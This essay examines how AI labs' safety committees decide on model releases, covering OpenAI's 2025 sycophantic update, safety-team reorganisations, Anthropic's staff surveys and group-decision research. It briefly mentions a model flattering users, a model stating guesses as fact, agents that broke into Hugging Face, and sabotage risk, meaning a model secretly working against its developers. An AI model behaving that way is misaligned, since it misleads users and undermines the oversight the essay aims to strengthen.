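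The automated evaluations of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and now says this was "the wrong call".

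The usual explanations of group failure do not fit this case. The testers voiced their doubt and the decision-makers knew about it, so encouraging more disagreement or appointing a devil's advocate to repeat the testers' case would have added little. Sharing information better might have helped a little, because OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on its models who might have recognised what the testers were sensing. But the company would still have had to weigh the testers' impression against favourable numbers.

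Whether it was reasonable to prefer the numbers depends partly on how often testers felt that something was off about an update that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI does not disclose. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw of this kind, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of flawed updates and 20 per cent of good ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 25 per cent chance of being seriously flawed. That is too high to ignore when checking would take only a few more days of testing.

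The favourable A/B test should not have lowered the estimated chance of a flaw, because people tend to like flattery. If 95 per cent of sycophantic updates and 80 per cent of good ones do well with users, a favourable result raises that chance slightly, from 25 to 28 per cent. OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence against the testers' concerns, even though a sycophantic update would also have won approval.

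### Why numbers tend to win

The newsletter Interconnects points out that OpenAI was checking something like hundreds of signals before release, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". A manager who approves a launch can point to the scores, but if she blocks it because of a tester's feeling, she has to defend that feeling to everyone who was waiting.

Experiments suggest that people favour numbers even when nobody will hold them to account. *Does Counting Change What Counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. People chose between options that each had a different advantage, such as one employee who was likelier to be promoted and another who was likelier to stay. The researchers randomly chose which quality to give as a number and which to describe in words or pictures. Participants chose an option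 more often when its advantage was given as a number, partly because numbers are easier to compare.

Numbers can even override direct experience. In *Specification Seeking* (2009), Hsee and colleagues let people try products and found that technical specifications still influenced their choices when the figures added little or no information. Individuals made these choices, mostly with low stakes, and a committee of specialists may be more careful.

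However, a lab that let any tester's unease overrule its measurements would probably make worse decisions. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with predictions from a formula. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent.

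But researchers can build such a formula only where they know what they are predicting and have past outcomes to check it against. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy. A committee can check whether its scores are relevant to the testers' doubts by asking which scores would have been worse if the testers were right. If none would have been, the scores are not evidence against those doubts, no matter how many scores there are.

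OpenAI changed its rules along these lines. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, and to do so on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also added sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase for some launches and promised to publish known limitations with each update. These rules are good, but they are hard to apply when a launch is due. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests, but that doesn't show what the company would do if the tests looked good and only the testers were uneasy.

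### Who tests and who signs

Testers know the most about the gaps in their tests, while the person who signs usually knows more about the consequences of delay. If one person does both jobs, they never have to explain a gap to anyone else. A signer who works far from the testers depends on the summary. A reasonable arrangement is for the lead tester to sign for what the team found and for someone outside the product team to sign for whether the fixes are sufficient.

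OpenAI has recently moved testing and model-building closer together. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that when Johannes Heidecke left that job in July 2026, the company planned to replace his role with an executive in charge of both research and safety. That executive could order researchers to fix a problem immediately, but would also be responsible for the progress that a bad test result would interrupt.

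The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work at the end of July, with separate people responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the company described the change as part of streamlining before it goes public. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

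In its denial on 18 August, OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget apologised for its original story and now understands that the only change was that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, left that post. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that day. The Next Web adds that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject.

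That division matters more for a sign-off than whether the team still exists on paper. The Next Web makes a fair case for the division, arguing that a central team's warnings can be "filed rather than acted on" and that specialists who sit with the engineers see problems sooner. OpenAI also restricted work on Astra about a week after the reported change, so the company could evidently still stop work. The drawback is that each leader can honestly sign off on her own subject while nobody signs off on the subjects together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were a problem of cybersecurity, monitoring and models working together. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group may combine such findings, but OpenAI has not said publicly who signs off on the whole.

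### A model sign-off record

A lab can prevent much of this loss by giving the committee a one- or two-page record instead of the slide.

| Field | What to write | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, instructions and filters tested, and every change since | The committee approves a model that nobody tested |
| Effort and access | Number of testers, hours, attempts, and whether they could switch off safeguards | A quick check passes for a thorough one |
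| Time | How long the testers asked for, how long they got, and when the company set the launch date | A deadline cuts the tests short and nobody mentions it |
| Not tested | Languages, tools and kinds of misuse that the team did not reach | Members take a lack of findings for a lack of danger |
| Open findings | Each one in the tester's own words, with its success rate | A summary turns a partial fix into "no blocking issues" |
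| Fixes | Who wrote each fix, who retested it and who judged it sufficient | Engineers approve their own repairs |
| Doubts without a number | What felt wrong, and which score would have moved if the doubt were right | Favourable metrics outweigh a warning they cannot measure |
| Signatures | The lead tester, the person accepting the remaining risk, and the changes that would cancel the sign-off | Nobody is responsible for the whole, or an old approval carries over to a new model |

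The seventh field would have mattered most for the April 2025 update, because someone would have had to write that testers found the behaviour slightly off and then name a score that contradicted them. In May 2024, if the testers had asked for longer than a week, the third field would have shown the committee how much testing had been cut to meet the launch date.

Nobody has published a trial of such a record, and the experience of the Dutch board members who filled in a balance sheet shows that a form can make people feel careful without improving their choice. The record also cannot recover an anomaly that never reached the red team. An outside assessor could sign too, but one who arrives for the last week of testing will face the same deadline as everyone else. The lead tester should read the final version before anyone else signs, because she can tell whether it still matches what her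 team found.

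## Running the meeting: first opinions, speaking order and votes

Even a thorough sign-off record may have little influence on a decision if the first person to speak says the model looks fine. The chair can reduce that risk by setting how members read the evidence, form their own judgements, discuss them and vote.

### Reading

Members should keep the documents in front of them throughout the meeting, because groups in hidden-profile experiments did much better with their information sheets than from memory. They should also see as much of the evidence as possible before settling on an opinion. Most of Faulmüller's students who chose a candidate after reading one list failed to change their minds when they read the other two. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) similarly describes how people who have found a satisfying answer tend to put their effort into justifying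 it rather than looking for a better one.

A lab could therefore circulate the papers without a recommendation and put the detailed findings before the summary. This is easy to do, but it helps little when a specialist already knows the result of her own test.

### Private judgement

Members have a good statistical reason to write down their own judgements before they talk. If people make independent errors, some of those errors cancel out when the group combines their answers. Bang and Frith cite studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which the majority view of doctors working independently was more accurate than the best single doctor.

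Members of a safety committee are not fully independent, because they all read the same reports. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of radiologists who examine the same X-ray. If the image is poor, it misleads all of them, and in the worst case their combined opinions contain no more information than a single opinion. Private judgements stop members from copying each other, but they can't correct a mistake in the reports.

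Writing down an opinion could also make a member cling to it, as Faulmüller's results suggest. But members will form opinions anyway, and Meyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups performed better when members gave their views before the discussion. A sensible compromise is for members to read everything first, then each write down a probability and the fact that most influenced it, knowing they will make a second estimate later. Changing 30 per cent to 50 per cent is probably easier than changing "release" to "don't release", though these studies do not test that.

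### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic has used the private judgements of its employees to help decide whether a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company, which is one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February, explains that the model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule this out. The company relied primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

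The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or was more pessimistic on reflection. It reported a final result of 0 of 16.

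METR, which saw the questions, criticised the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance below 50 per cent, so the result would still have been 0 of 16 if all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 per cent. The main question also appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold.

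Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied higher risk, so the number of people who thought the model was over the threshold could fall but not rise. If one of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR, which saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, had no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone, but it warns that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. A fairer method for a committee would be to question everyone, or a random selection from both sides.

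Anthropic did publish the original split, and it prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk as though the threshold might be close. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the months the model had already been in public use.

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50 per cent chance of qualifying after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations with the respondents would lower these numbers, as they had last time, but it did not hold them. The survey also carried less weight in the decision, which rested mainly on the company's own daily use of the model. The Responsible Scaling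 Officer judged that use by talking to employees and observing their work.

Respondents also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reasonably asks what the survey question was and how long respondents spent answering it.

The system cards for two later models report no staff survey on the threshold and rely mainly on daily use. In June, Anthropic supported its judgement on Claude Mythos 5 with examples from a sample of 886 uses, including 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In September, it described the weaknesses of Claude Mythos 5.1 in general terms. A lab can learn a lot about a model from daily use, but colleagues who discuss the model every day do not form independent opinions of it, and an officer who gathers their impressions informally has no count of how many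 disagree.

### First opinions

Once everyone has written down a judgement, it is probably a mistake to go round the table and hear them all. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments in which people solved fewer hidden profiles after learning what the other members preferred.

According to the researchers, participants who knew what the others wanted did worse because they paid less attention to the facts the others supplied. Jarrett (2010), in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that a memory test supported this explanation. In the last experiment, 180 students in 60 groups of three held real discussions to choose among job candidates, and groups that started by exchanging preferences were far less successful.

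Research on directive leaders already suggested that the chair should hold back her own view, and these experiments are a reason for every member to do the same. A biologist can report that two of 40 attempts still get past the filter, then wait until the committee has heard what everyone knows before saying whether she would release the model. The participants were choosing job candidates and had no professional stake in the answer, but following this advice has almost no downside for a committee.

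### Speaking order and cascades

Members' verdicts can mislead a committee even when everyone listens carefully and reasons well. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each member has run a separate test that is right 70 per cent of the time. Members announce their verdicts in turn without describing their tests, and a member who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own test.

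The first member's test indicates that the model is safe, and he says so. The second says "safe" too, so the others can infer that her test agreed. The third member's test indicates danger. Each favourable test multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.7/0.3, and her own multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. The odds are therefore

(7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3

This leaves a 70 per cent chance that the model is safe. Given what she knows, the third member is right to ignore her own test and say "safe". She would have said so whatever her test showed, so the fourth member learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. If the model is dangerous, there is a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two tests are both wrong, and then every later member will approve it, however many there are.

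Voting in turn does more harm in larger committees. With nine members, a majority reaches the wrong verdict 16 per cent of the time if they vote in turn and 10 per cent of the time if they vote at once. With five members, the figures are 18 and 16 per cent. With three, voting in turn makes no difference, because the first two members form a majority whenever they agree. Many safety committees are probably small, so cascades are a smaller risk for them than members who stop listening.

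The example also assumes that everyone's test is equally good. If the third member's test were right 90 per cent of the time, she would put the chance that the model is safe at only 38 per cent and would speak up. The problem would also disappear if members described their evidence along with their verdicts, because the fourth member could then count the third test himself, which is another reason to ask for facts first. If members speak in turn, it makes sense to start with the most junior, who have the most reason to defer, but this advice is plausible rather than proven.

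### What happened on two expert committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members used to vote one after another. In 2007 the agency moved to simultaneous voting so that nobody could follow another member's vote.

It is hard to establish whether members were following each other. They heard the same presentations and discussion, so they could have voted alike without being influenced by earlier votes. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, the economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of earlier votes from that of shared evidence. They concluded that some herding occurred. The finding is useful because the voters were experts judging real drugs, but it depends on how well the model describes how they would have voted on their own.

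Knowing that outsiders will read what was said is another influence on committee members, and the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee provides evidence about it. Its members long assumed that their exact words would stay private. In 1993 they learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Federal Reserve then began publishing each transcript several years after the meeting.

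In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after the change and found that members became less willing to openly disagree with the chairman's proposals. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analyzed the transcripts by computer and compared members with more and less experience, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. They found signs that members prepared more carefully but also conformed more, and their measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more.

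Both bodies differ from a lab's committee. FDA panellists do not work for the company whose drug they are judging, and the agency makes the final decision. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee hold public office, and their votes set policy. Members of a lab's committee are employees whose colleagues want to launch the product, and OpenAI's committee may not vote. Lab members may therefore feel more pressure to agree than the FDA's experts did, and simultaneous voting could help them more. The Federal Reserve's experience is a weaker guide, since a lab does not normally publish its committee's discussions. It does suggest that a verbatim record may make members both more careful and less frank. A lab might get most of the benefit by recording each member's reasons but not the discussion that led to them.

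### Discussion in a committee that already agrees

Group polarization is the tendency of a discussion to push members further in the direction they already lean. If most members of a safety committee arrive mildly in favour of release, the theory predicts they will leave strongly in favour. One explanation is that members mostly hear arguments for the majority's side. Another is that people want to hold the group's favoured view at least as firmly as their colleagues do. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both.

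Researchers have reproduced the effect many times since the 1960s, mostly in laboratory groups that had no real decision to make. It is less consistent elsewhere. In deliberative polls, where citizens discuss a policy with balanced briefing papers and a trained moderator, groups have not reliably become more extreme. A safety committee may resemble these groups more than the laboratory ones if it has a good chair and balanced papers, but not if it reads a one-sided summary.

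Members can also be right to become more confident. If three members each think a model has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, and each relies on separate evidence, together they should be about 93 per cent sure, but if all three rely on the same report, they should still be 70 per cent sure. A chair who notices that everyone has become more confident can ask which new fact persuaded them.

A lab has no good reason to replace discussion with a poll, because discussion also has advantages. Bang and Frith conclude that small groups make excellent use of their members' knowledge when they can talk without time pressure, because members can examine the evidence behind each opinion and are generally more impressed by a good argument than by a confident manner. Groups do worse in hidden-profile experiments, including the one with Dutch board members, but researchers design those experiments to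 make the first impression wrong.

### Voting

A simple majority vote treats a member who is almost certain and one who is nearly guessing as equals. Meyen and colleagues examined an alternative that weights each vote by the voter's confidence. If a member believes that her verdict has probability c of being right, her vote gets the weight

ln(c / (1 − c))

Suppose two members favour release and are each 55 per cent confident, while the third opposes it and is 90 per cent confident. A majority vote would release the model. If votes are weighted by confidence, the first two have a weight of 0.20 each and the third has a weight of 2.20, so the committee should hold the model back, with about 86 per cent confidence.

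In the experiment, 21 students in seven groups of three watched rapid sequences of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. Each student saw a different sequence and recorded a verdict and a confidence level before the group talked. The confidence-weighted formula, applied to these private answers, was as accurate as the groups' real decisions, and a simple majority was less accurate. The groups gave confident members extra influence, though somewhat less than the formula does.

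The formula works only if members judge independently and know how reliable they are. People judge their own reliability well in this task, but Bang and Frith report that they are often overconfident about hard problems. Safety committees rarely find out whether they were right, so their members have little chance to learn how reliable they are. A committee would be unwise to decide by formula, but a chair who sees two lukewarm votes for release and one very confident vote against should hear more from the third member before going on.

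Members should vote simultaneously, in writing, and explain their votes afterwards. A vote is also worth taking when the chair alone decides what to recommend, because she learns how many members disagree.

### A 60-minute meeting

This procedure assumes that members have read the full reports beforehand.

| Minutes | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Members reread the sign-off record and the list of open anomalies in silence, and keep the papers in front of them | Good for having the papers at hand; plausible for reading together |
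| 10–15 | Each member privately writes the probability that the safeguards are inadequate, and the fact that matters most. A secretary collects the answers | Mixed: independent judgements help, but early opinions can stick |
| 15–35 | Members report facts without saying what they would do, starting with evidence that only one of them has seen. The chair speaks last | Good for holding back preferences, including the chair's; plausible for the order |
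| 35–45 | The secretary shows the range of estimates without names, and members discuss the reasons for the highest and the lowest | Plausible |
| 45–50 | Everyone writes a second estimate and votes at the same time | Good for larger committees; little to gain for three or four members |
| 50–60 | Members read out their votes and reasons, and the chair makes a recommendation or asks for more evidence | Plausible |

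A committee that needs a shorter meeting should cut the 20 minutes set aside for facts last. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, so they could each write down an estimate and a reason before they talk. This would take five minutes and would show whether they had each reached the same view or one had deferred to the other.

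## Choosing a form of dissent that works

Even a well-run meeting can go wrong if every member arrives with the same mistaken view and nobody challenges it. Experiments give more support to finding a person who really disagrees than to the usual advice of appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against whatever the others favour. But many of these experiments measure only how people talk or think, and a livelier discussion is of little use to a safety committee if it doesn't change the decision.

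### Genuine disagreement

The best test is *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), in which students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The facts followed the same pattern as in the Dutch board members' task, so candidate C was the best of the four, but each student's information sheet made the others look slightly better. In pre-tests, 87 per cent of students who saw the complete profiles chose C, compared with 11 per cent of those who saw a partial sheet.

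The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed the sheets in. The experimenters then formed groups of three based on these preferences. Because there were four candidates, members could disagree and all be wrong, so the experimenters could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was right. They told each group that its members' information differed and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they set no time limit. The results cover 135 groups.

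| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three members favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed raised 71 per cent of the available facts and talked for 26 minutes on average. Groups that agreed raised 54 per cent and talked for 15 minutes. In one of these, the members found that their preferences matched and stopped without mentioning any facts. The researchers' analysis suggests that disagreement worked by getting groups to talk more about candidate C, even when nobody had wanted C at the start. It made no difference whether two members opposed one or all three wanted different candidates.

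A dissenter can therefore be useful even when she is wrong, because she keeps the others from settling too early. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it rests on 2 successes in 28 groups against 12 in 46, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance. The larger jump to 62 per cent also needs some caution, because the experimenters could not randomly assign students to favour C, and those who did may have been better judges or more persuasive.

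A safety committee can get this benefit from a mistaken dissenter only if it considers more than two options. If the choice is to release a model or hold it back, and the majority is wrong, anyone who disagrees must be right. The majority and the dissenter can both be wrong if the committee also considers other options, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers, releasing it without web access or delaying the release by two weeks.

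The 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus looks less encouraging. Only 12 per cent of the groups they tried to divide chose the best candidate, compared with 24 per cent of groups whose members all had information favouring the same candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two explanations. First, Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members conflicting information, and at most 27 per cent of their groups had the intended pattern of preferences. Second, they set two members against two, which may put less pressure on either side to reconsider.

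The Dutch board members' results were also discouraging, as a lone supporter of the best candidate lost the argument in all seven groups in which everyone disagreed. In the 2006 experiment, 59 per cent of groups in that position succeeded. If the board members had had the same chance, the probability of seven failures would have been 0.41^7, or about 0.2 per cent, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Their time limit is a likelier reason, though nobody had warned them that their information differed. A lab may therefore gain little from inviting a dissenter to a meeting with a fixed end time.

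None of these experiments shows what harm disagreement does when the majority is right. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite other research in which disagreement lengthened discussions and made groups less cohesive. A mistaken objection that delays a safe model by two weeks also does harm, though usually less than releasing a dangerous model would.

### Devil's advocates

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy improves decisions. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that middle managers made better strategic decisions with a devil's advocate than when they sought consensus, but accepted those decisions less readily.

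The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is more sceptical. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments in every group. In one version, participants believed she was giving her own opinion. In the other three, they knew the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Participants in one of these versions knew she privately agreed with the position she argued, those in another knew she disagreed with it, and those in the third did not know what she thought.

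Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, even the one who believed her own argument, so being asked to dissent was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth describes an earlier experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive, and all of them favoured a low sum. A supposed group member argued for a high sum, using the same words either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. Participants who faced the devil's advocate then had more thoughts supporting their own position, while those who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing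 a part because they cannot change that person's mind. In a safety committee, a devil's advocate might therefore leave members feeling that they have dealt with the objections.

Both of Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas individuals came up with, not whether a group chose correctly. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) did not measure whether groups chose correctly either, though its participants were 201 employees and managers. In that study, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

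### When an assigned critic improves the decision

Two experiments tested assigned dissent on hidden profiles and measured the groups' decisions. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, gave 28 groups of three students four tasks in a row, such as choosing a flat or a manager. In half of the groups, each member had to argue for each of the three options in turn, for three minutes each, whatever their own view.

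Groups that used the procedure raised 44 per cent of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38 per cent in groups that talked freely. The gap grew as they got used to the procedure, but their decisions were no better. Across both kinds of group, only 7 per cent of decisions on the three hidden-profile tasks were correct, and no group chose the correct option unless a member had preferred it from the start. When a majority favoured one option before the discussion, the group chose it 91 per cent of the time. The experiment was small and had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it cannot rule out a small one.

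The other experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), found that groups with a devil's advocate did make better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The researchers thought this conflict could make a decision harder to carry out, and they recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising each other's ideas constructively.

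Differences in what members knew beforehand probably explain much of the disagreement among these studies. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that in earlier research on devil's advocates, such as the studies Schwenk combined, every member had the same information. A critic could help each of them think harder about it, just as she could help someone deciding alone. In a hidden profile, members need facts that somebody else has, and a critic who argues well may not have them.

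Sharing the missing facts is not enough either. Much as Faulmüller did, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (*Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*) found that people who had formed an opinion from partial information hardly ever chose the best option, even after reading the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore argue that groups need to discuss information more thoroughly and judge it with less bias. Taking turns as an advocate helped with the discussion, but it didn't give members a reason to distrust their first judgement, whereas hearing a different conclusion from a colleague who has seen some of the same evidence does.

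The strength of the first impression also matters. In 76 per cent of Greitemeyer's hidden-profile cases, all three members began with the same wrong favourite, which is hard for any procedure to correct. Waddell and colleagues acknowledge that their own gain might be smaller in such cases. Researchers have not yet settled these questions. Sohrab, Waller and Kaplan reviewed three decades of hidden-profile research in 2015 and concluded that studies had given limited attention to important aspects of how teams work.

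A devil's advocate is therefore a reasonable choice when everyone has read the same file and agreed too easily. If the biologist and the security engineer each know something the other does not, the chair would do better to look for a real difference of opinion. The chair can do this easily by comparing the private estimates that members write at the start of the meeting. If four members put the chance that the safeguards are inadequate at 5 per cent and the fifth puts it at 30 per cent, the committee has a genuine dissenter, and she should be among the first to present her facts. If all five write 5 per cent, the chair could invite an employee who is known to oppose the release.

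### Expert roles and pre-mortems

Some remedies, such as telling the whole group which member knows most about each subject, do not require anyone to disagree. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser et al., 1995) tested this remedy with groups of three discussing a murder mystery, in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Telling members privately about their own expertise did not bring more of the extra clues into the discussion, but announcing everyone's expertise to the group did. When an expert's role is public, she knows the others expect her to contribute, and they know whom to ask.

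Nicholson and colleagues also list expert roles among the measures that have improved decisions. But naming a single expert may not be enough. In another experiment, experts contributed more when the group knew who they were, but the other members did not contribute more. A chair should therefore assign every member a subject and announce the assignments at the start. For example, one member could answer for the biology tests, another for the monitoring system, and a third for the product team's plans for the model.

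In a pre-mortem, members imagine that a decision has already failed and write down why. A safety committee might be told, "It is three months after the release, and the model has helped someone attack a hospital network. What happened?" Because everyone has to criticise the plan, no one has to seem difficult by objecting alone.

Gary Klein, who developed the pre-mortem, wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Advocates often cite this figure, but the experiments behind it, reported by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in *Back to the Future* (1989), do not support the word "correctly". They examined how many reasons people gave and of what kind, but not whether the reasons were right. Treating the outcome as certain made a difference, while placing it in the past did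 not by itself. The chair should therefore say that the release failed rather than ask how it might fail.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested pre-mortems in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 students a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan more than a general critique or a list of pros and cons did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is bad, and the experiment did not test whether students could tell good plans from bad ones.

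The experiments by Nicholson and colleagues are more useful here because they measured decisions and found an improvement. That is promising, but the result comes from one research team, and the experimenters already knew the answer to the problem they set. A pre-mortem takes perhaps ten minutes, so a committee does not need much more evidence to try one after a provisional vote.

### An internal critic

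Labs can also ask employees to review a decision in writing before the committee meets. Anthropic did this with its first report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model will secretly work against the company or its users. The report, published in October 2025, concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and the company's other models at the time was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, agreed with the overall conclusion in a separate review that Anthropic published alongside the report.

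A review team falls between a devil's advocate and a genuine dissenter. The company assigns it to look for faults in a report, but the team is free to agree with the report. Readers can therefore take its objections as real opinions, which they cannot do with someone who had to object. Writing also gives the reviewers time to follow an argument through, and the report's author cannot interrupt them.

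The weakness of internal review is that the reviewers work for the company whose report they are judging, and may hold its shares. Their agreement is informative only if they would have disagreed with a worse report. A lab could give outsiders some evidence that they would have by publishing the first draft's main conclusions, the changes the review led to and the objections the authors rejected. It should also count how often its reviewers recommend against a release. If they have never done so in 20 releases, someone should find out whether all 20 were fine or the reviews are too gentle.

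In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company whose staff have to argue against their own decisions. After researching a stock and deciding to buy it, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then have to answer questions about it. Nemeth is generally critical of role-playing, but she thinks this comes close to authentic dissent because the writers have to take the possibility of error seriously. Her opinion isn't based on an experiment, but it fits her results, since playing a part for a few minutes is very different from spending several days looking for one's own mistakes.

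| Remedy | Effect on discussion | Effect on decisions | Sensible use in a safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine dissenter | More facts, longer discussion | Large gain in the 2006 experiment, none in 1985 | Whenever private estimates differ; allow the meeting to overrun |
| Devil's advocate | More facts, sometimes more personal conflict | Gains when members share the same information; mixed when they do not | When everyone has read the same file and agrees quickly |
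| Public expert roles | More facts that only one member knew | Probably a gain | At every meeting, with a subject for each member |
| Pre-mortem | More facts shared, less confidence | A gain in one team's experiments | After a provisional vote |
| Written internal review | Not measured | Not measured | Before the decisions with the most at stake |

### AI models as extra reviewers

A lab with too few specialists might ask AI models to serve as extra committee members, but groups of models have much the same trouble with hidden profiles as groups of people. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four copies of a model have to choose where to evacuate people. All four know that one town has hotels ready and a bridge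 leading to it. Only one copy knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other copy knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single models that had all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. Human groups chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 23.3 per cent for groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With all the facts, GPT-4.1 scored 73.3 per cent and people 60.4 per cent, so the GPT-4.1 groups evidently had trouble sharing what each member knew.

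The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and labs now use far more capable ones. It would be risky to assume that greater capability alone has solved the problem, because better individual reasoning did not reliably improve group performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67 per cent, while a version of GPT-5 set to reason very little did 75 percentage points worse in groups than alone with all the facts. Larger groups did not help either. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups worked on different tasks.

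Assigned dissent also had mixed results in groups of AI models. On three tasks, telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent. The same instruction cut accuracy from 89 to 31 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A lab that adds an adversarial AI reviewer without testing it could therefore make a good system worse.

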